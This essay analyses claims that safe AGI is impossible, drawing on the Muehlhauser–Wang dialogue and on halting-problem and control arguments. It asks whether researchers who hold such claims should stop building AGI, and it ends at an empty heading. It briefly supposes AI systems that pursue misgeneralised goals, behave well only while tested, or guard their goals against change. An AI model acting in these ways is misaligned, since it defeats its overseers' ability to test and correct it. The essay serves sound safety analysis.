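# Should researchers who think friendly AI is impossible stop working on AGI? The argument, and the charge of motivated reasoning

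## What do people mean when they say friendly AI is impossible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers working towards AGI have said that nobody can make it safe, or at least that nobody can guarantee its safety, but have kept working on it. Critics struggle to understand why these researchers would help build something they believe can't be made safe.

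*Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) contains the full text of an early argument about AGI, conducted by letter in April 2012. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute at the time, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Pei Wang was an AGI researcher at Temple University and edited the field's journal. Wang wrote that there would be "no way to design a 'safe AI'", and in the same letter he rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to slow down research that makes AI more capable. Whether those two positions are consistent depends on what Wang meant by "no way". People who call safe AGI impossible make at least four different claims, some of them much weaker than they sound.

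### The basic terms

People define AGI differently. Muehlhauser defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently in pursuit of one's preferences, and AGI as a system with at least human-level intelligence in virtually every domain. Wang meant a computer system that follows roughly the same principles as the human mind and adapts to its surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. He thought Muehlhauser's kind of AGI would never exist. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and defined AGI as systems that do scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and is a still hypothetical AI well beyond the most capable people. Much of the argument about impossibility concerns superintelligence, on the assumption that an AGI would go on to improve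 itself.

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the same Singularity Institute. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used it for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky was defining behaviour, regardless of the mechanism that produced it. He wanted the behaviour to hold in systems far beyond human ability, which ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed. "Safe AGI" is a plainer term for much the same thing.

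Some people call friendly AI impossible because every AI carries some risk, but the term never required zero risk. Yudkowsky did write that a perfect Friendly AI would create zero risk, but he was describing an ideal that designers may imagine before they have to make compromises. In the same passage, the perfect software takes twenty lines of code and has a telepathic user interface.

Researchers now more often speak of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. A related idea is control. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than thirty published definitions of friendly AI, alignment, control and similar terms, and condensed them into the single problem of how people can stay safely in charge while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. But control differs from friendliness,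 because an AI that nobody could overrule might still treat people well, much as a good parent treats a small child. A proof that people cannot control superintelligence would therefore not prove that superintelligence cannot be friendly. Public debate tends to blur this distinction. For example, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, treats "the control problem" and "the alignment problem" as the same problem and Yampolskiy's paper as having settled it.

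Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, and safety research makes them less dangerous. Muehlhauser's example of safety research was extracting coherent preferences from human beings, which he thought people could study without knowing how to build an AGI. Some work does both. For example, training a system to follow instructions more faithfully makes it easier to restrain and easier to sell.

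Extinction risk, or "p(doom)" in the field's slang, is a person's stated probability that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Definitions of the event vary, and a figure means little without a time span. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, when Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization, Yampolskiy first asked over what period, and Fridman offered a hundred years. Estimates vary enormously. Field contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, that the probability is effectively zero.

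### Four claims under one word

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) noticed that AI researchers sometimes use "impossible" to mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and sometimes to mean "I can't see any way to do that". He admitted that he had only ever used it in the second sense. A good new idea can quickly overturn that kind of claim, but it can get around a valid proof only by showing that the axioms don't describe the real case.

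**Strict impossibility** is the claim that no AGI can be safe, whoever builds it and however long they take. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closer to it than any other well-known researcher. In a 2022 paper, he used Yudkowsky's distinction, said he was concerned with mathematical impossibility, and concluded that the control problem "is not solvable". In an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared controllable superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said its builders would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, no matter how much it improves itself, who hacks it or what data it encounters. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and would have people build only narrow systems for particular problems, such as curing specific diseases, so he is not among the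 researchers who think friendly AI is impossible but work on AGI anyway.

Calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a very strong claim because, as Yudkowsky points out in a passage that Yampolskiy himself quotes, it generalises over every possible design of mind. One counterexample would be enough to refute it, and human beings are minds too, some of them nice. Yampolskiy's reply, which he gave on the podcast, is that nobody has ever made a safe human being either, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. This is bearable because people are roughly equal in power, so a group of them can restrain any one. He thinks that would no longer work against something a million times smarter.

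Yampolskiy's paper covers only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and he leaves the easier and middling cases to later work. He expects technology to force humanity to face the worst case eventually, but his result doesn't cover an AGI that reached human level and stayed there.

Yampolskiy's wording also varies. In the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*, he says that he does not think it possible "to indefinitely control superintelligence", which is compatible with controlling it for quite a while. In the sentence of the 2022 paper that calls the problem unsolvable, he allows that people may get "safer AI", then adds that anything short of 100% is insufficient where human existence is at stake. Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*,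 which he co-wrote, also rules out "only probabilistic confidence" on control and alignment when the stakes are so high. So when Yampolskiy goes from "nobody can guarantee safety" to "safety is impossible", he also assumes that only total safety counts and that it has to last forever.

How much the "for ever" matters depends on how fast the yearly risk shrinks. Suppose that a superintelligence carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, independently of other years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten years, 37% for a hundred and under 1% for five hundred. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain eventually. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every year as safeguards improved, the total risk over all future time would stay below 2%. Yampolskiy has reasons to expect that the risk would not shrink, chiefly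 that developers cannot test for behaviour they cannot predict, and that a system able to do novel science is much harder to predict than one that books flights. These are claims about how AI systems will develop, and one could reject them while accepting the arithmetic.

It also helps explain his famous 99% figure. The notes to *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, describe the figure as "an impossibility claim rather than a calibrated forecast".

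**The no-guarantee claim** is that nobody can prove or assure an AGI's safety in advance, though the AGI may turn out safe. This is Wang's position. He said there is no way to design a safe AI, and compared the case with parents, who can't be required to have only babies that will never become criminals. Most babies never become criminals, so the comparison suggests a weaker claim than the strict impossibility his remark seems to express when quoted alone. He expected an AGI's goals to change with its experience, so a friendly AI would owe more to its education than to its design. Two days later he said more precisely that there can be no AI with "guaranteed safety or friendliness", though researchers should always do their best to make AI safer.

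Taken alone, this is a modest claim. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, either. A person could hold it while putting the risk of disaster at one in two or at one in a million. Wang and Yampolskiy make nearly the same comparison, to a human being whose good conduct no one can ensure, but draw very different conclusions from it. One reader of the 2012 exchange asked the question that divides them, which is how dangerous an average person would be to everyone else if given significantly superhuman power.

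**The not-in-time claim** is that safe AGI is possible in principle, but no one will achieve it in the time available, or with present methods. Yudkowsky has held some version of this for many years. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he allows that friendly AI might be beyond human ability, but thinks it more likely that the problem has a solution and no one will get around to finding it in time. He has since become much more pessimistic, and expects an AGI built along current lines to kill everyone. He still insists that none of the difficulties is impossible to overcome in principle. He says people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from a century in the future they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But as things stand, he thinks the first serious failure would leave no one alive to try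 again.

Yudkowsky doesn't ask for a guarantee either. He would settle for a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a shockingly low bar by ordinary engineering standards, and it puts him far from Yampolskiy, who regards even a much safer AI as insufficient. The two men are about equally pessimistic, but for different reasons. When Muehlhauser conceded to Wang in 2012 that Friendly AI "looks impossible right now", he also meant "I can't see any way to do that", and he intended to keep looking. He added that problems often look impossible shortly before somebody has the few insights that make them clear.

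**The substantial-risk claim** is only that an attempt at safe AGI has a considerable chance of failing. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models). In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* makes clear that he was giving a personal view and called the risk from present models low. His estimate does not imply that safe AGI is impossible. His view is not unusual among specialists. Field cites an earlier survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%.

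Strict impossibility implies the no-guarantee claim, since nobody can guarantee safety that cannot exist. The reverse is not true, and much confusion comes from people who argue for the weaker claim and then write as though they had established the stronger one. The not-in-time claim contradicts strict impossibility but is compatible with a high estimate of the risk. Hubinger seems to lean towards it when he adds that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

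A person's p(doom) is a poor guide to which claim they hold. Someone might say 99% because they think no safe design exists, or because they think one exists but nobody will find it soon enough. More years of research wouldn't change the first estimate but could greatly lower the second. The claims also have different implications for whether care, time or the identity of the builder could make a difference.

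| Claim | Speaker | Can care help? | Can more time help? | Does it matter who builds first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict impossibility | Yampolskiy, or nearly | No; it can only delay the failure | No | No |
| No guarantee | Wang | Yes, though never down to zero risk | Yes, though it will not yield a proof | Yes, if some builders take more care than others |
| Not in time | Yudkowsky | Too little, with present methods | Yes; time is what people lack | Hardly, unless one builder solves the problem beforehand |
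| Substantial risk | Hubinger | Yes | Probably, if safety researchers make use of it | Yes, perhaps a great deal |

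## Has anyone shown that safe AGI is impossible?

Several people have tried to prove that safe AGI is impossible, or something close to it. Most of their arguments draw on two results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Alan Turing proved that no program can answer certain yes-or-no questions in every case. Both results are sound, but people disagree about how much they have to do with AI safety.

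### Proving that an AI is powerful, and proving that it is friendly

In September 2006, Shane Legg, a doctoral student who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published the outline of a proof that nobody could ever prove a powerful AI friendly. He was arguing against Yudkowsky's hope of showing in advance that an AI would be friendly. Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, discussed a closely related problem in his 2010 blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem*, which asks how an AGI could keep its original goals while it rewrites itself and becomes incomprehensible to its makers.

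In his outline, Legg argued roughly that a proof that an AI is both powerful and friendly would have to include a proof that it is powerful, and that Gödel's results rule out such a proof once the AI is powerful enough. The argument turned out to be unsound. One problem is that nobody needs to prove an AI powerful to prove it safe. An engineer can show that a dam would hold against a flood of a certain height without proving that the flood will come. Someone could likewise try to prove that an AI would harm no one even if it were extremely powerful.

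Legg did prove a related theorem, which appears in his doctoral thesis and in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). It concerns predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it.

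For every predictor there is a sequence it can't learn. You can produce one by running the predictor, writing down the opposite of the symbol it guesses, and repeating. The predictor will get every symbol wrong. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Powerful predictors do exist, but one that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must therefore be at least about *n* bits long.

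Legg then showed that mathematicians can't find very powerful predictors by proof. Suppose someone picks a large *n* and writes a program that goes through all possible proofs, one by one, until it finds a proof that some particular predictor can learn all sequences up to complexity *n*, and then prints that predictor. The program is short, because apart from some fixed code it only has to contain the number *n*, and even a million takes only about 20 bits to write down. But a program that prints a predictor is a description of it, and a predictor this powerful has no description much shorter than *n* bits. So when *n* is large enough, the search can never succeed, and no such proof exists. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, which is only 125 characters of ordinary text.

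He concluded that developing very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental. He also extended the result to reinforcement learners, systems that learn from rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

The theorem is about proving what a system can do, and has no bearing on how the system uses that ability. Its standard is also very demanding, because the predictor has to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including ones that take extremely long to compute. Legg showed that a single simple predictor can learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, although that predictor would be far too slow to use.

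So the theorem doesn't support strict impossibility. It gives the no-guarantee claim some indirect support, since people who discover powerful AI by experiment probably won't have a proof that it is safe. Legg did not treat the lack of a proof as a reason to give up. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he argued for making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because it would probably be the one that mattered.

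### Harm and the halting problem

The best-known impossibility argument concerns harm directly. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it and the standard reply in an essay for a contest on AI risk run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

The argument starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing proved that no program can always tell which is which. Suppose there were such a program, called Checker. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, which runs Checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Checker predicts. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop, and if Checker outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Checker is wrong either way, so no perfect Checker can exist. Legg's unlearnable sequence relies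 on the same trick.

To get from halting to harm, take any program P and any input x, and assume that P does nothing but arithmetic, so that running it hurts nobody. Now write a new program:

```
run P on x
then harm people
```

This program harms people if P stops on x, and otherwise it never reaches the second line. Anyone with a perfect test for harmful programs could use it to find out whether any P stops on any x. But Turing proved that nobody can do that in general, so there is no perfect test for harmful programs.

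The same proof works for properties other than harm. Replacing the second line with "print a poem" proves that no perfect test exists for programs that print poems. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends this to every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

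The standard reply is that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, while engineers choose which programs to build. Here is one that provably stops:

```
n = 10
while n > 0:
    n = n - 1
```

The number starts at ten and falls by one on each pass, so the loop ends after ten passes. Nobody needs a solution to the halting problem to see this. It is also easy to write a program of the same length that defeats everyone:

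```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
```

This program stops only if some even number above two is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to settle whether such a number exists. An engineer who needs a program that stops should use the first kind.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point with calculators. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will always behave like a calculator, but companies still make good calculators. Turing's result also allows for a checker that sorts programs into "safe", "unsafe" and "don't know" without ever making a mistake, as long as it puts some programs under "don't know". Developers who ran only the programs marked "safe" would lose some harmless programs but avoid all the harmful ones. They could run an AGI only if the checker could mark it "safe", and neither Turing nor Rice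 proved anything about whether that is possible.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this reply but don't think it settles the matter. They expect a highly intelligent system to be able to carry out any computation, given enough storage, and they cite a 2023 result that language models with external memory already can. They put the burden on AI developers to show that they can build very intelligent systems that, like calculators, lack this ability.

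A program that runs other programs can be universal and still have provable limits. If its language has no command for deleting files, then no program written in that language will delete a file, provided that the underlying software and hardware work. So I think the main concern should be whether harmful behaviour can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation, rather than universality itself. For an AGI, this is much harder to rule out than file deletion. An AGI that only talks to people could still do harm by persuading them of something, and nobody knows how to define "harm" precisely enough for a proof.

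There is also a practical difficulty. Programmers write the ten-pass loop and know why each line is there, whereas developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and don't get to choose a structure that makes the proof easy. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove such a system safe, but it comes from how people build AI at present, not from computability theory. The theorem establishes only that there is no general test, which is weaker than even the no-guarantee claim because it leaves open a guarantee for some particular AGI.

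### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy relies on a wide range of arguments. He and a co-author had already reached part of his conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016). They thought fundamental limits on verification would prevent any proof of friendliness. They also thought friendly AI would be harder to build than AGI in general, partly because developers couldn't test it in small steps, so unfriendly AGI would probably come first. They didn't think people could leave the checking to a smarter AI, because someone would first have to verify that AI.

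Yampolskiy (2020) writes in *On Controllability of AI* that computer scientists normally make sure a problem isn't unsolvable before they put resources into solving it. He could find no published proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling AI can be solved. The proposed methods of control either limit what a superintelligence can do, with closed environments, off switches and tripwires, or shape what it wants. He reports general agreement that the limits are temporary at best, so the system's motives have to be right, probably from the design stage.

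Building a machine that follows orders won't work either, in his view. Orders conflict, human language is ambiguous, and a machine could follow an instruction literally with disastrous results. Some orders are paradoxical, such as "disobey this order", which nobody can obey. He thinks a solution would look more like an ideal adviser that understands what people really want. But people would not be fully in control of an adviser wise enough to know which orders to ignore.

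I find this last dilemma persuasive as an argument about control, because an AI can't combine perfect obedience with perfect judgement whenever the person giving the orders has poor judgement. It is much weaker as an argument about safety. An AI that fails to obey a paradoxical order hasn't hurt anyone, and refusing to help with a murder makes an AI safer.

The argument from research practice is weak as well. Lacking a proof that a problem is solvable does not prove that it is unsolvable, and people have solved many problems without first proving that they could. Yampolskiy's introduction says the control problem is not solvable, but he also writes in the same paper that "we currently don't know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence.

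The most serious objection is to Yampolskiy's use of the worst case. He reasons that anyone who could control a self-improving superintelligence could also control easier systems. This is true, but it doesn't follow that easier systems are impossible to control if a superintelligence is. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is, as far as anyone knows, intractable in the worst case, yet route planners still find the best answer for thousands of cities. Yampolskiy may be right that people will eventually have to face the worst case, but this is a forecast.

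His arguments support the claim that safety can't be guaranteed, especially his argument about verifying the verifier. They establish strict impossibility only if "safe" means completely safe.

### Predicting something more intelligent

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting what an AI will do is a more basic problem than aligning it, because knowing that an AI is aligned means knowing what sort of outcome it will tend to bring about.

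A natural response is that one can predict a system's end result without predicting its steps. Someone watching AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can't predict its next move but can be fairly sure that it will win. The two authors answer that this requires knowing the system's goal, and developers don't write goals into the systems they train. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. Its makers assume that its goal is to solve mazes, but it has actually learned to seek red ground, and its behavior in the maze fits either goal. When they let it out and give it access to red paint, it starts painting the ground red.

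So far this is a problem for present methods of training. To show that the problem may be insoluble, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer what they call the self-prediction argument:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons in order to find out where they lead.
2. A reliable safety test for an AI would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could run the test on itself.
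3. The AI would then know in advance how its deliberations about harmful actions would turn out, which contradicts the first step. So there can be no such test.

The first step is compatible with determinism. An outsider with a complete description of someone's brain might be able to predict what that person will choose for dinner. But the prediction would take far more computation than the choice itself, so it wouldn't help the person avoid having to choose.

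I think the argument goes wrong in the move from the second step to the third. A safety test only has to show that an AI's decision will fall within certain limits, not predict the decision itself. People can often predict this much about themselves. A decent person who is still deciding whether to cook pasta or ratatouille knows they won't poison their guests. Knowing this doesn't cut their deliberation short, because they were never considering poison. The argument therefore works only against an AI that might seriously consider harming people, and whether every sufficiently intelligent AI must do so is what is in dispute.

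The authors also raise an objection to their own argument and largely concede it. The argument concerns certainty, but people often predict their own decisions with high probability. The authors accept that their argument has no force against tests that give probabilities. They respond that, with stakes this high, a probability is useful only if it comes with a provable margin of error, and that nobody has a method for producing one for the kind of system likely to become an AGI. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem of 1970, under which anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. A controller for an AGI might then have to be as complex as the AGI and just as much in need of control. But the theorem applies to the best possible regulator, and many useful regulators fall far short of that, such as a thermostat, which keeps a room comfortable without containing anything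 like a model of the air.

They also write that if an AI system turned out to be harmless after its release, but nobody had known this beforehand, it "wasn't safe in the sense required". This is a reasonable standard for deciding what to release, but it makes their suggestion that AGI may be "inherently unsafe" a version of the no-guarantee claim. They say that their argument doesn't show alignment work to be doomed, and that it rests on intuitions that could be wrong.

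### A theorem about "safe" AGI from 2025

Believers in strict impossibility could cite *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose main result is that, under certain formal definitions, a system that is safe and trusted cannot be an AGI. The definitions are unusual. A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is "trusted" if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

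The proofs draw on Gödel and Turing. In a simple example, a program Q asks the AI whether Q will ever stop. If the AI answers yes, Q runs for ever. If the AI says anything else, or declines to answer, Q stops. Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so an AI that never makes false claims has to decline, and Q stops. A person who trusts the AI can work this out and correctly say that Q stops. The person can therefore answer a question that the AI can't, so the AI isn't an AGI in the sense defined.

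The same problem arises for people. Smith can't truthfully answer the question "Will you answer no to this question?", but a bystander who expects Smith to keep quiet can truthfully say that Smith won't. This hardly shows that the bystander is cleverer than Smith. An AI that cured diseases, ran companies and declined to answer trick questions about itself would fail the paper's definition of AGI but meet nearly everyone else's.

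"Accurate" would also have been a better word than "safe". An AI that makes only true statements could still help someone build a weapon, and a chatbot that gets dates wrong may be harmless. The authors limit their conclusions to their own strict definitions, so the theorem is not evidence that AGI must be dangerous.

The paper distinguishes between whether a system is safe and whether anyone can establish that it is, a distinction that applies far beyond its theorem. A system can be safe even if no one can establish that it is, so the no-guarantee claim differs from the claim that safe AGI is strictly impossible. People can also trust an unsafe system because their evidence is incomplete, which is a reason to take the no-guarantee claim seriously.

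### What a careful reader may believe

None of these arguments proves that safe AGI is strictly impossible, and the formal ones probably can't. Each constructs a special case that defeats a predictor or checker by doing the opposite of what it predicts. One such case is enough to refute the claim that a method always works, but a proof of strict impossibility would have to cover every design, including the well-behaved ones. Nobody has produced such a proof, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first defining harm mathematically, which the people hoping to prove an AI safe have been unable to do.

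The no-guarantee claim is much better supported. There is certainly no general test for harmful programs. Nor is there a proof that AI systems trained by current methods are safe, or a way to estimate their risk with a known margin of error. It is reasonable to expect this to remain true for some time, but whether it always will is an open question. Wang thinks it will because an AGI's goals would change with its experience. That is a claim about how minds work and doesn't rest on any of these theorems.

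The theorems don't make disaster likely, either. The no-guarantee claim is compatible with almost any level of risk. Someone who believes the risk is very high needs other grounds, such as evidence about how training affects a system's goals or how much time is left to improve the methods. These questions are worth debating, but they concern whether people will make AGI safe in time and leave open whether safe AGI is possible.

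## If safe AGI is impossible, should researchers stop working on AGI?

Suppose an AGI researcher comes to believe that nobody can make AGI safe. Whether she should give up her work depends on several other things she believes. Written out in full, her argument for stopping would go something like this:

1. Nobody can make AGI safe.
2. An unsafe AGI would probably cause a catastrophe.
3. My work brings AGI nearer.
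4. If I stopped, the harm would be smaller or would come later.
5. No benefit of my work outweighs that harm.
6. So I should stop.

A researcher who believes that safe AGI is impossible has accepted only the first premise of the argument for stopping. Nobody can breed a dog that is certain never to bite, but breeders don't have to stop breeding dogs, because most dogs never hurt anyone badly.

People who reject the conclusion disagree with different premises. Muehlhauser rejected the first, since he hoped a few good insights would make friendly AI look possible after all. Wang mostly disagreed with the second. A safety researcher may reject the third if her work doesn't make AI more capable. Someone who says others will build AGI anyway rejects the fourth, and someone who says the benefits are worth the risk rejects the fifth.

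The first two premises also have to use "safe" in the same sense. If "safe" means certain never to do serious harm, the first premise is well supported, but the second needs evidence of its own. If "unsafe" means bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, the second premise is true almost by definition, but the first becomes a claim of strict impossibility, which nobody has proved. Anyone who accepts the first premise in the first sense and the second premise in the second sense will think the argument is stronger than it is. A fair version would use the first sense throughout and give separate reasons for expecting a catastrophe.

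### Why Wang wouldn't slow down

Muehlhauser and Wang's letters of April 2012 are a good test of the argument because Wang seemed to accept so much of it. Muehlhauser began by listing several statements, including that AGI is likely this century, that it might destroy humanity, and that a good outcome will take careful effort. Wang had told him privately that he agreed, depending on what "AGI" meant. Muehlhauser thought that anyone who agreed should want to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research so that the first AGI would be safe, but Wang replied that this was wrong.

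His main reason came from his view of intelligence as adaptation. An adaptive system derives new goals from old ones using its current beliefs, which come from experience. Its later goals therefore needn't follow from the ones its designers gave it, and the designers could fully control those later goals only by controlling everything the system experienced.

Muehlhauser agreed that some goals would change, but only those that are means to something else. A commenter on the dialogue gave the example of someone who starts a PhD, doesn't enjoy it and takes up surfing instead. Their plans have changed completely, but they may have wanted to be happy all along. Muehlhauser expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued, an agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if its future self still wants it.

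Another commenter illustrated this with a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe and is considering whether to care about stored energy instead. The machine predicts that there will eventually be 10³² paperclips if it keeps its present goal and 10³⁰ if it changes. It has to judge both futures by its present goal, so keeping that goal looks a hundred times better.

The calculation is correct, but it applies to a machine that has one clear goal and changes it only by deliberate choice. Wang was describing a machine whose goals drift as it learns, without any deliberate choice. Both views are worrying, because an AGI that started with bad goals would keep them if Muehlhauser was right, and one that started with good goals could lose them if Wang was right.

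Wang thought stable goals wouldn't be enough. People would have to agree on the goals, and they agree on almost nothing. Even an AGI with the right goals could do damage through ignorance in a new situation. He accepted that designers could guarantee safety by keeping a system's goals, knowledge and resources fixed, but said the result would be an ordinary computer, not an intelligent one.

This left education, which for Wang meant controlling an AGI's early experience. He thought people would learn how to do this by interacting with "baby AGIs". They would have to build the baby AGIs first, so he rejected the idea of working out how to make AGI safe before working out how to build it. Muehlhauser answered that researchers could study many safety problems, such as determining what people want, without an AGI. He also complained that nearly all the money for AGI research went into capabilities.

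### The bird flu comparison

Wang had written that higher safety could come only from "more research on all related topics". Muehlhauser asked whether Wang thought this was true of every subject. The virologist Ron Fouchier had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, and Muehlhauser asked whether humanity should vigorously look for ways to make the altered virus even deadlier to learn more about safety. He added that he wasn't comparing AGI research with supervirus research in general, only trying to understand Wang's objection to slowing down.

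It was a good question, because most people think some research is too dangerous to be worth what it would teach. Wang didn't discuss the virus, but answered that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow their research for safety, though they were welcome to promote their own.

A commenter who sided with Wang thought the comparison was to the wrong period in the history of virology. By 2012, he argued, virologists knew enough about flu to tell which experiments were dangerous. He thought AGI research was more like virology in 1892, when Dmitri Ivanovsky was doing some of the earliest work on viruses and it would have been silly to tell him to stop until he could show that studying them was safe. The same commenter, or one who agreed with him, also distinguished science from technology, using the example that schools teach atomic theory without handing out atomic bombs.

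The distinction works for atoms because a long and expensive process separates the theory from the bomb. Someone else in the thread doubted that AGI would leave such a gap. Once people know how to build an AGI, somebody will probably build one soon, whether or not anyone has solved the safety problem. So the safety research has to be finished by the time the capabilities research is. Wang's own proposal makes the gap even smaller, because he wanted to learn about safety by building AGIs and teaching them, whereas Ivanovsky could study a virus without creating a new one.

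### "Biting Pei's bullet"

The most damaging reply to Wang came from a reader who accepted his position for the sake of argument. The reader thought that if making an AGI is like bringing up a child, but with a much less certain outcome, it "sounds like a really bad thing to be trying to do", because people aren't very good at bringing up children and some children grow up to be awful. Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research, since there is no point in paying for something impossible, but no reason to keep funding capabilities research.

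This is a strong objection. The chance of a catastrophe from AGI is the chance that somebody builds an AGI multiplied by the chance that, once built, it causes a catastrophe. If the first is 80% and the second is 50%, the overall chance is 40%, and halving either number would reduce it to 20%. Slowing or stopping capabilities research is meant to lower the first number, and safety research is meant to lower the second. Anyone who thinks safety research can't work has given up one of these two ways to reduce the danger, and so has more reason to use the other.

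Several readers concluded that if safe AGI is impossible, researchers should stop working on AGI. One thought that Wang's pessimism about friendly AI should make people "even more keen to stop AGI research". Another wrote that if AGIs must have unpredictable goals, Wang should either show that such AGIs would be safe or start speaking out against AI. A third summed up Wang's view as being that AI is terribly dangerous but the Singularity Institute can do nothing about it. Someone replied that AGI researchers could do something, by not making AI more capable.

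However, the arithmetic depends on numbers that it doesn't provide. If an AGI had one chance in a million of causing a catastrophe, there would be little reason to stop building it, even if nobody could lower that chance. One of Wang's defenders argued that an AGI's teachers would have far more control than a child's parents do. They could monitor its thoughts, raise it in a virtual world and copy the designs that turned out well.

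Critics doubted that this control would last. Engineers can test a Boeing 747 before it carries passengers, and it flies the same way with or without them. An AGI might recognize a test and behave better during it than after its release. It might also think too fast to be taught. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, an hour for its teacher would be like more than a year for the AGI. Wang's defender reasonably replied that the developers could run the machine more slowly. That would help only while they kept it slow, and a government that wanted a faster AGI might take a copy and speed it up.

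### Was Wang rationalising?

Some readers suspected that Wang was defending his career. One suggested that the Singularity Institute try to persuade students instead of established researchers, because students would lose less by deciding that AI research was dangerous and so have less reason to deceive themselves. Another cited the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

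A more specific complaint was that Wang's conclusion left everything as it was. He never considered whether researchers should prioritize some kinds of work over others. The reader who made this complaint thought he saw status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever people are already doing, and said he would have respected Wang's view more if Wang had wanted less safety research. This complaint is at least about something Wang wrote. He explained why other people had no good case for making him slow down, but not why the existing pace was right.

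The same suspicion could apply to the Singularity Institute, which did safety research and was asking for more of it and less of the kind of research Wang did. One commenter said it looked as though the institute wanted a bigger slice of the pie. Both sides were recommending more of their own work, so no one can tell from self-interest alone which was right.

Wang's position is also more consistent than his critics allowed. He held the no-guarantee claim but did not think AGI would probably be dangerous. He expected that nobody would ever build the kind of AGI Muehlhauser feared, and he warned against banning research because of "imaginary risks". He also thought people could make an AGI safer by educating it, and could learn how only by building one. In terms of the arithmetic, he thought capabilities research would lower the second number as well as raise the first. Someone with these beliefs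 can say there is "no way to design a 'safe AI'" and keep working on AGI without contradicting themselves.

One reader defended Wang by arguing that it was too early to know whether friendly AI was possible, and that more research was needed to find out. The day might come when the only prudent thing to do was to stop AI research cold, the reader said, "but today is not that day". This was a sensible position in 2012, when nobody was close to building an AGI. But someone who holds it should be able to say how they would recognise that day, and Wang named no result that would make him stop.

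The weakest part of Wang's case is the step from "we can learn this only by building it" to "so we should build it". Parents can make mistakes with a first child and do better with the second because a badly brought-up child usually can't do much damage to the rest of the world. The same would be true of an AGI much weaker than people, but at some point a stronger AGI could do much more damage, and Wang didn't explain how researchers would know when they were getting close to that point. He argued against slowing down on the grounds that people didn't know enough about AGI safety to be sure of anything, but that is just as good a reason not to assume that carrying on is safe.

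### What "stop" could mean

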